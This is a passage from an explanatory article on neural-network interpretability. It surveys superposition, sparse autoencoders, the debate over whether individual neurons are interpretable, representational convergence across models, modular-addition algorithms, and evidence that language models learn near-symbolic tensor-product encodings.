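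So far, this only shows that the activations look right, so Nanda's team then ablated frequencies. Removing any one of the five made the network worse, while removing all the others lowered the loss. The team also used their account of the algorithm to look back at training. By measuring only the part of the network that did the trigonometry, they saw it forming gradually, well before test accuracy suddenly jumped.

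Nobody had put circles into the network or the training data. The mathematics was already known, but it is a surprising way to add. The same method, with different frequencies, appeared again when the team trained the network from other starting weights. But other researchers have since found networks that use other algorithms for the same task.

This case was easier than most because the network was tiny, Nanda's team could run every possible input, and modular addition has a mathematical theory that suggests what to look for. No one has a list of all possible sentences, or of the concepts a language model might use to process them.

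### Superposition

Researchers could try to study a large network by recording what activates each of its units, usually called *neurons*. In early attempts, they found *polysemantic* neurons, which seemed to have several unrelated functions. A famous one in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. The activations of two neurons form a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions but can fit three features pointing 120° apart. A feature's reading is how far the activations extend along its direction, with negative values counted as zero. When only one feature is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which count as zero, so the result is exactly right. When two are present at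 strength 1, both read 0.5, so the network still identifies them but halves their strengths. Superposition therefore lets a network store extra features with little error when features are rare and seldom occur together.

Features can interfere with each other much less when a network has more neurons. With 1,000 neurons, the network has a space of 1,000 dimensions, in which two random directions overlap by only about 3% on average, so it could hold far more than 1,000 features with little interference. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed that small networks trained on artificial data with rare features do store more features than they have dimensions, using directions that overlap.

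Polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition, though, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating them. For example, a network might store two features along the diagonals between two neurons' axes. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the features are perpendicular and don't overlap.

Evidence that networks *compute* in superposition has been weaker than evidence that they store information in it. In one artificial example, a network seemed to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. According to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, the network's advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs and disappeared when the experimenters removed the mixing.

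### Sparse autoencoders

If the features are directions that overlap, someone has to find the directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to do this without labels. Its first layer turns a pattern of activations into a much longer list of strengths, one for each feature it might contain. Its second layer multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, to rebuild the original activations. Training adjusts both layers to lower this loss:

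loss = (distance between original and rebuilt activations)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The second term is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, so each input uses only a few features. Without it, the autoencoder could spread every input across thousands of features and rebuild it almost perfectly, which would explain nothing. λ sets how much the penalty counts. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest few dozen strengths. People, or more often language models, then look at the inputs that activate each feature and write a description of the feature.

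In 2023 Anthropic used autoencoders to study a small language model with 512 neurons in its single layer. One autoencoder broke the neurons' activity into 4,096 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. A rater scored features and neurons on how well they fitted a description. The median feature scored 12 out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The next year Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model mentioned the bridge whatever people asked it, so the feature affected behaviour as the researchers would expect from its description.

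These results made sparse autoencoders the most popular tool in the field for a while, but their loss function can favor features that the network doesn't have. Suppose a network stores "red" and "triangle" as perpendicular directions, and an input contains both at strength 1. An autoencoder that lists them separately has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. One with a "red triangle" feature halfway between them can rebuild exactly the same activations with a single entry of strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. A researcher who finds "red triangle" on the list therefore can't be sure whether it came from the network or from the autoencoder.

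The rebuilt activations are also only approximate. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that substituting them for the originals at a single layer of a language model usually makes its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao largely agreed, but thought that autoencoders should also get credit for how well people can explain their features. Nanda replied that it is hard to convert a loss into computing power, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors.

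### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

In 2025, researchers began to compare sparse autoencoders on practical tasks with methods that need less compute, and the autoencoders did poorly. *AxBench*, by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tested whether methods could detect a given concept in a text and steer a language model towards it. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task. The best detector used a simple calculation, subtracting the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. For steering, no method beat asking the model in the prompt.

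Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features, even on kinds of prompt missing from the training data. By December 2025, Nanda and the rest of the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where they could measure progress, as they explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

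Defenders of sparse autoencoders had two good replies. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov pointed out that people were choosing features for steering by which inputs activate them, but a feature that reliably detects a concept may have little effect on the output. When the three researchers chose features by their effect on the output instead, steering worked two to three times better, and nearly as well as methods trained on labelled examples.

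Kenny Peng and colleagues give the second reply in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. In the tests that sparse autoencoders failed, the experimenters had chosen the concept in advance, and a probe is hard to beat when labelled examples are available. But researchers can't use a probe to find a concept that nobody has thought of. For anyone who wants to learn something new from a network, this reply matters more than the benchmark scores. Discovery is also a harder test, because people have to learn something from the features that they didn't already know, and it has to be true of the data and not only of the autoencoder.

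### Are the neurons readable after all?

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers' turn to sparse autoencoders was based on a mistake. He makes this argument even though he helped Chris Olah find the original evidence for superposition.

That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image network. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car detector that fed into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was using spare capacity in the dog neurons to store the car, so that later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata has since looked again and found no later neurons that retrieve it. The last layer of InceptionV1 had also seemed to contain almost no readable neurons, which Cammarata attributes to the network's design and weak tools for inspecting it. Cammarata retrained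 the network at the same size and on the same data, with improvements that are now standard, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

Superposition and Cammarata's account also lead to different predictions about small networks. If a network with too few neurons uses superposition, unrelated things should start to share a neuron. Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that related things shared neurons instead. A small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for them.

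Neurons in language models can have positive or negative activations, which may mean different things, so Cammarata counts each neuron as two *poles*. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata's team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Many apparent oddities are offshoots of the main job. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then during training came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

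The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three. Cammarata admits this and offers the number only as a rough guide. People can easily find a theme in passages they have already seen, so a better test of a description is whether it predicts how the neuron will respond to new ones.

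In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues ran tests of this kind on another Qwen model. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is a fairly easy comparison, because random text is unlikely to mention a neuron's topic, such as Colorado. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. In the parts of the model they studied, ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each word raised the loss by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

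Whenever a neuron in a transformer fires, it adds the same fixed pattern to the activations, scaled by how strongly it fires. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working with Anthropic, therefore studied what each neuron adds as well as what sets it off. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the Gospels. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist, although it would look polysemantic if judged only by what sets it off.

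Shone and Dunlap read the patterns using a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The technique picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

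In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks like those on which sparse autoencoders had done poorly. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. At detecting harmful text, they generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which are still the better choice when you know what you are looking for. Neurons have one clear advantage over sparse autoencoders. They are already part of the network being studied, so they can't be artifacts of a second network trained to interpret it.

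### The objections

The essay drew a lot of attention and some criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the reactions that MIT Technology Review gathered. Chris Potts of Stanford, one of the researchers behind *AxBench*, considered it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still unknown.

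Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Researchers can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons work together to produce an answer, just as someone can know the meaning of 90% of the words in a language and still be unable to follow a conversation in it.

The number of neurons involved is an obstacle. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the ablation test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each word or piece of a word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has far more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect description of each neuron, 286,000 descriptions would be too many for anyone to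 read and understand as an explanation of one word.

Readable neurons wouldn't get rid of superposition either. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared set of activations called the *residual stream*. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons but only 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, so the patterns its neurons add have to overlap. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the stream, where space is limited, but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, both sides of the dispute were correct about different parts of the network, and researchers probing the residual stream still have to deal with overlapping patterns.

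Narrower questions may need far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched its verbs to their subjects. That is still a lot to keep in mind, but a person can check them one by one. When a model was given a city and had to name its state's capital, small sets of neurons represented single steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

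## Do separately trained networks learn the same thing?

Linguists and psychologists can learn little from a structure that changes with every training run, because it reflects the run rather than the data or the task. Researchers have to compare separately trained networks to find out which structures recur.

Researchers usually compare two separately trained networks by giving both the same inputs and looking at how each one arranges them in its latent space. Comparing the networks neuron by neuron doesn't work well, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. There is therefore no reason for neuron 12 in one network to match neuron 12 in another. The layers may also have different numbers of neurons.

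### Three similarity measures

Suppose two networks process pictures of a dog, a wolf and a teapot. In the first network's latent space, the dog is 2 units from the wolf, the wolf is 4 from the teapot, and the dog is 5 from the teapot. In the second network, the corresponding distances are 10, 25 and 30. The order of the pairs from closest to farthest is the same in both networks, although the distances aren't proportional.

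*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares the order of the distances. A researcher ranks the distances between all pairs of inputs within each network, then calculates the correlation between the two sets of ranks. The two networks above would score 1, the maximum.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) also takes the sizes of the numbers into account. The researcher starts by subtracting the average activations from the activations for each input. Then, for every pair of inputs (including each input with itself), the researcher multiplies the two patterns number by number and adds up the products. The total is large if the patterns point the same way. If *K* is the table of totals for one network and *L* is the table for the other, then

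CKA = (sum of *K* × *L*) ÷ √((sum of *K*²) × (sum of *L*²))

where each sum runs over all the entries. The score is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other. Rotating a whole latent space, or stretching it equally in all directions, makes no difference.

*Mutual nearest neighbours* depends only on which inputs are closest to each other, not on how close they are. For each input, the researcher lists its *k* nearest neighbours in each network and calculates the fraction of neighbours the two lists share. The score is the average of these fractions. A metro map and a street map of the same city would score fairly well, because mostly the same stations are next to each other on both, even though the metro map distorts the distances.

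### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows that real things cast on the wall. A photograph of a lighthouse and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same thing. According to the hypothesis, networks that learn from photographs and networks that learn from sentences will both recover the structure of the world behind their data if they get good enough.

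To test this, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks with different designs, training tasks and datasets. The networks that could handle many new visual tasks had similar nearest neighbours for each image. The weaker networks shared fewer neighbours, even with each other.

The more surprising evidence came from comparing vision networks with language models. Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to the vision networks and the pictures' captions to the language models. They checked whether two captions that were close together in a language model, such as those for a lighthouse and a harbour, belonged to pictures that were close together in a vision network. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often this was true. Language models that matched a vision network more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

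Earlier researchers had tried a more practical test called *model stitching*. They joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another, training only a simple layer in between, and the combined network still worked well. Others connected a vision network to a language model through a single linear layer, and the combination could answer questions about pictures. Such simple connections could work only if the two networks in each pair represented information in compatible ways.

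Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons for convergence. One is the contravariance principle, which says that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Another is that a larger network can compute more functions, so the best solution is more likely to be among them. But they note that networks that learn from different senses may never have all the same information, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

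### How similar are unrelated networks?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of this apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Two networks with nothing in common can get a high similarity score, and the score tends to be higher for larger networks.

Part of the problem is that layers can be very wide. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so if a layer has many more units than there are inputs, even meaningless activations will barely overlap between inputs. In the table that CKA uses, the entries for each input paired with itself will then be large and the rest will be close to zero, so the tables for two such layers will look alike whatever the networks have learned.

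Gröger and colleagues show that the CKA score expected by chance grows roughly as *d*/*n* for *n* inputs and layers of *d* units. With 1,001 inputs, two unrelated layers would score about 0.01 if each had 10 units and about 0.1 if each had 100. The growth slows for wider layers because CKA can't exceed 1, but purely random activations still score about 0.5 at 1,000 units and 0.8 at 4,000.

Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower chance level, *k*/(*n* − 1), which doesn't depend on width. With 1,001 inputs, each input has 1,000 possible neighbours. If *k* is 10 and the networks are unrelated, each of the 10 neighbours in one network has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being on the other network's list, so the expected score is 0.01. The highest score Huh and colleagues found between a language model and a vision network was about 0.16, which is far above chance but means that fewer than two in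 ten neighbours were the same.

Depth inflates the scores too. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks ought to match, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If 144 people each flip a coin ten times, they will average about five heads, but the luckiest will probably get nine or ten. The highest score for unrelated networks likewise rises with the number of pairs compared, but slowly, with an expected increase at most proportional to the square root of the logarithm of that number.

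### The shuffling test

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how similar the networks look when the pictures and captions no longer match. They keep the pictures in order and shuffle the captions, so the picture of the lighthouse might go with a caption about a football team. The networks are as wide and deep as before, but any remaining similarity is due to chance. They use the same shuffle for every layer, compare every pair of layers again, and record the highest score.

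After repeating this a few hundred times, they find a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(original score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

or zero if the original score is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score stays at 1. When they tested this on random numbers, the inflated scores fell to zero.

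Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison by Huh and colleagues, using 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairings of a language model with a vision network. Before the correction, CKA scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86. After the correction, the correlation fell to 0.45, and they no longer saw a systematic rise with model size. The trends also disappeared for other measures that compare whole latent spaces, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

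Better models therefore seem to converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them, even between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues found no similarity beyond chance when they used a version of CKA that focuses on nearby inputs but still compares how near they are. They call their revised claim the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

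This claim is weaker than the Platonic one but compatible with it. If two networks placed all their inputs at the same distances from one another, each input would have the same neighbours in both, but the neighbours can also match when the distances differ. Gröger and colleagues also say only that they found little evidence of wider convergence, which doesn't prove that there is none.

### Connections without distances

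*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) pointed out a flaw in this comparison. Mutual nearest neighbours differs from CKA both in being local and in ignoring distances, so the result could mean that networks share only their local structure, or that they share structure at every scale but not the exact distances.

To find out, You and colleagues needed a measure that covers the whole space but ignores distances. They used a *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. It can be built by linking the two closest inputs, then repeatedly adding the next shortest link, skipping any that would join inputs that are already connected. The tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that appear in both networks' trees.

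After the shuffling correction, all 204 pairings scored above chance, and scores generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that the shared structure extends beyond local neighbourhoods, but their two measures overlap more than this suggests. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its single nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The correlation of 0.968 between the tree scores and the nearest-neighbour scores is therefore not so surprising.

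Their distance test is more informative. They kept the same links but gave less credit to links whose lengths differed between the networks. After putting both networks on a common scale, they divided each link's shorter length by its longer one and raised the result to a power. A higher power makes the test stricter.

| Power | Credit for a link 10% longer in one network | Nearest-neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
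|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores were bound to fall as the test became stricter. More importantly, the advantage of larger models also shrank at both scales. The results for videos and text were similar. Larger models share more links, but there is much less evidence that the lengths of those links are converging.

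None of this settles what the networks are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about its target. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and prefers the more modest reading that networks may share a statistical model of whatever produces their data. The difference matters for the Wikipedia captions and pictures, because people chose what to photograph and what to write about it. Networks could agree on which items are neighbours because the world is organised that way, or because people organise it that way. Cognitive scientists might find the second possibility just as interesting.

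### Clocks and pizzas

In small networks, researchers can compare whole algorithms as well as arrangements of inputs. Nanda's team had concluded that their modular-addition network placed numbers around a circle and added their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some seemed to use a different method but also got every answer right.

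They called the method of adding angles the *clock*, and the new one the *pizza*. A pizza network also places the numbers around a circle, but then it finds the point halfway between the two numbers being added. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, and the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies on the line that runs from 1 o'clock through the centre to 7 o'clock. So do the points halfway between 8 and 6, and between 11 and 3, which also add up to 2. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line closest to the halfway point. The areas around the lines look like slices of pizza.

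This method has a weakness with numbers that are opposite each other on the clock, such as 10 and 4. The point halfway between them is the centre, which is on every line. The pizza networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with only one circle, its accuracy dropped to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

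The weakness also provides a way to tell the methods apart. If *A* and *B* are the angles of the two numbers and *C* is the angle of a possible answer, the networks should score that answer as follows:

clock score = cos(*A* + *B* − *C*)

pizza score = |cos((*A* − *B*)/2)| × cos(*A* + *B* − *C*)

A clock network's confidence should therefore be the same for all its right answers, while a pizza network's should be lower when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. For 9 and 5, which are 120° apart, the extra factor is 0.5. Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle in a suspected pizza network and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

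The choice of method seemed to depend on *attention*, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. The clock method has to multiply values from the two numbers, which attention can do, while the pizza method needs only simpler operations. As Zhong and colleagues strengthened attention, networks switched quite sharply from pizzas to clocks. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clear circles, and the others used lines or more complicated curves.

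This looked like a serious problem for the idea that networks converge. If small changes in design lead networks to learn different algorithms for adding two numbers, they seem unlikely to converge on a task as complicated as language.

### One algorithm after all?

More recent work suggests that the clock and the pizza are much more alike than they seemed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped all the neurons that used the same circle and plotted each group's inputs together, rather than looking at neurons separately. Both networks produced nearly the same flat disc of halfway points, which means the supposed clock was also a pizza.

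They found the same thing when they trained hundreds of new networks. They also proved that, if each neuron responds to the sum of two waves, one for each number, each group of neurons can form only two shapes: the disc, or a doughnut-like surface that becomes the disc when flattened. The clock pattern can't occur under these conditions, which their networks nearly always met. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. The circles in the account by Nanda's team are still there, but sums of waves describe the first layer of neurons better than the products the team had proposed.

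*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had already described what the networks have in common. The paper compares their shared algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and together the groups leave only one.

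So whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how closely you compare them. They may use different circles and different neurons but narrow down the answer in the same way, and researchers took about two years to see this in networks that only add. The explanation also may not cover every network that Zhong and colleagues trained, since many of them didn't form clear circles.

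### Same picture, different insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more striking example of networks that produce the same output in different ways. The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. A visitor picked a favourite from 15 pictures, the site made random changes to the network behind it, and the visitor chose again. Visitors didn't have to aim for a particular picture, and over many rounds they came across butterflies, cars and a skull.

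Kumar and colleagues took the layout of the bred skull network, gave it new random weights, and used ordinary training to make it draw the same skull. The two skulls look identical. Because the only inputs are positions in a picture, the researchers could also draw each neuron's activations as a picture. The bred network's neurons show symmetrical patterns from early on, with separate ones for features such as the eyes and the mouth, while the trained network's neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of its skull match only in the final output.

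In the bred network, changing one weight might open the skull's mouth, and changing another might make it wink. In the trained network, almost any such change distorts the skull in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it handles the two sides of the skull separately, and *entangled*, because features that should be independent affect one another.

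The trained network might still have an orderly representation if its features lie along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Kumar and colleagues tested this by plotting the main directions in its activations and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the bred network still changed in meaningful ways.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models also have fractured representations, but their evidence for this is much weaker, and they don't claim that ordinary training always produces them. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but made mistakes with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate methods for counting different things. Later models got this right. Mistakes like these can have other causes, and correct answers wouldn't prove that a model has a single method,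 as the skull example shows.

The skull is only an indirect challenge to the Platonic hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues expect networks to converge when they have to do many tasks, and drawing one fixed picture is a single narrow task. A network that had to draw thousands of different skulls would benefit more from representing symmetry once and reusing it. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it. They also doubt that more data would help with subjects at the edge of human knowledge, where examples are few.

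A different kind of training may help. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress and rebuild the first network's activations. They added the error in the rebuilt activations to the first network's loss, which favours regular patterns because they are easier to compress. With this addition, ordinary training produced a network that drew a Picbreeder butterfly almost perfectly and had more regular activations, though they judged this by eye. They also measured how quickly a transformer learned to divide modulo 97. With the added loss, it typically needed about a twelfth as many training steps before it could solve problems it hadn't seen.

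## What have language models shown about symbols and grammar?

A similarity score can show that two networks place the same sentences near each other, but not how either network represents a sentence. A sentence's meaning depends on how its words are arranged. Logicians, linguists and programmers usually represent arrangement with symbols, discrete items that fit into a structure such as a formula or a syntax tree, but a network has only lists of numbers with which to represent it.

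In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this was a serious problem for connectionism. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which makes sense if thoughts have parts that the mind can rearrange. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could only think this way by implementing a symbol system, and that the symbols would then explain its thinking. Many connectionists instead expected networks to make symbols unnecessary. Paul Smolensky took a position in between, and in 1990 published a way to store symbolic structures in vectors. He was proposing how networks could work, and the networks of the time were too weak to show whether they would learn to work that way by themselves.

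### The binding problem

If a network represents a sentence by adding the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, because the order of addition doesn't matter. The simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis has this weakness. To tell the sentences apart, the network has to bind each word to its position. Cognitive scientists call the question of how it could do this the *binding problem*. The network could learn one vector for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object, but it would then need a separate vector for every pairing of a word with a position.

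Smolensky's method builds the pairings from reusable parts. Each word or other item is a *filler* with a vector *f*, and each position is a *role* with a vector *r*. The *tensor product*, written *f* ⊗ *r*, multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The encoding of the whole structure is

encoding = *W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b*

where Σ adds up the products for all the pairs, *W* is a table of weights that can stretch and rotate the result, and *b* shifts it.

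Pairs of letters make a small example. Let A be 1 and C be 3, so that the tensor product is ordinary multiplication. Let the role "first" be (1, 1) and the role "second" be (1, −1), and leave out *W* and *b*. Then

CA = 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (4, 2)

AC = 1 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, −1) = (4, −2)

Half the sum of the numbers in (4, 2) is 3, the number for the first letter, and half their difference is 1, the number for the second. Neither 4 nor 2 stands for a letter by itself. The same two calculations on (4, −2) give 1 and 3. A layer of a network could easily do these calculations because they are weighted sums, although a person looking at the pairs would probably see no structure.

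### Replacing part of a network with a formula

In August 2026, Smolensky and three colleagues reported that ordinary networks seem to learn encodings like these. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) used a procedure called DISCOVER, which is easiest to understand on a small task.

They trained ten recurrent networks to reverse lists of up to six letters. In each network, an encoder turned the list into a single vector, and a decoder turned that vector into the reversed list, so the vector had to contain every letter and its position. They then fitted Smolensky's formula to the encoder, adjusting *f*, *r*, *W* and *b* to bring the formula's vectors as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, they removed the encoder and gave the decoder the formula's vectors for new lists. If the decoder still reversed the lists correctly,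 the formula had captured what the decoder needed.

The researchers have to guess the roles. When they numbered each letter from both ends of the list, the decoder got at least 99.98% of the new lists right in all ten networks. Numbering only from the right worked nearly as well, and numbering only from the left worked badly, which makes sense because the task starts at the right. The null baseline failed. It gave every letter the same role, so the formula recorded which letters were present but not their order.

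The result held for other designs, including transformers, and for two other tasks, copying a list and interleaving its two ends. With numbering from both ends, average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and design, and 97.3% in the other. There is evidence that the formula didn't fit well merely because it was flexible. It did worse with roles based on a letter's neighbours, even though it then had 729 roles to adjust instead of 21. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on their original order, the formula without positions did well.

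### From letters to language models

At each layer, a language model has a vector for every *token* (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), rather than one vector for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector for a full stop would summarise the sentence before it, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. They tested seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. The decoder always recovered simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet". It usually recovered more than 85% of lists of nouns and more than half of a set of more complex sentences, where a single wrong word counted as failure.

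The formula could replace the full stop's vector in all seven models with little or no loss of accuracy. For the complex sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on syntax. So the full stop's vector seems to encode mostly the order of the words, not a syntax tree.

Since the decoder was a new network, this didn't show that the language models themselves use the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore studied one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, while it did six tasks in four domains:

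| Domain | Task |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out sums such as 7 + −6 × 3 |
| Logic | Pick the conclusion that follows from two premises |
| Computer code | Predict what a short Python program returns |
| Language | Turn a sentence into the passive, the present tense or a question |

The researchers replaced the model's vectors at every layer for all parts of the input that varied between problems. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and represented each token's vector as a record of the earlier tokens as well as the token itself. With these substitutes, GPT-OSS was almost as accurate as with its own vectors. The largest average drop was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic.

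### Moving "clever" to another noun

If the model's vectors are sums of bound pairs, it should be possible to change one pair without changing the others. In "The spy helped the clever poet", McCoy and colleagues subtract the formula's encoding of "clever" as an adjective describing the object and add its encoding of "clever" as an adjective describing the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as it would to "The clever spy helped the poet".

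In the present-tense task, edits that moved an adjective worked 98% of the time. Edits that moved a whole relative clause worked 96% of the time, even though one of the verbs had to change from singular to plural. In arithmetic, one edit changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits like this worked about 98% of the time. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

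The researchers could generally change which word was present by editing only that word's own vectors. They could move a word only if they also edited the traces it had left in the vectors of other words, so GPT-OSS seems to spread information about structure more widely than information about identity. Edits that respected word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed, so GPT-OSS relies on more than word order, at least in the language tasks where the researchers tried this.

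The formula might still have learned a separate encoding for each pairing, such as C in third place, without any reusable parts. To check, McCoy and colleagues left some pairings out when they fitted it. If the networks stored every pairing separately, the remaining data would not show how they encode the missing ones, and the formula would do no better than chance. For a list with three unfamiliar pairings, chance is one in six, because three letters can fill three places in six ways. The formula did much better than chance in nearly every case. The exceptions were one type of transformer trained to interleave lists, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

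### Almost symbols

McCoy and colleagues don't think this proves Fodor and Pylyshyn right. They favour Smolensky's view, *limitivism*, that networks are nearly, but not exactly, symbol systems. An edit that works 90% of the time targets something the model uses, but in a true symbol system it would always work.

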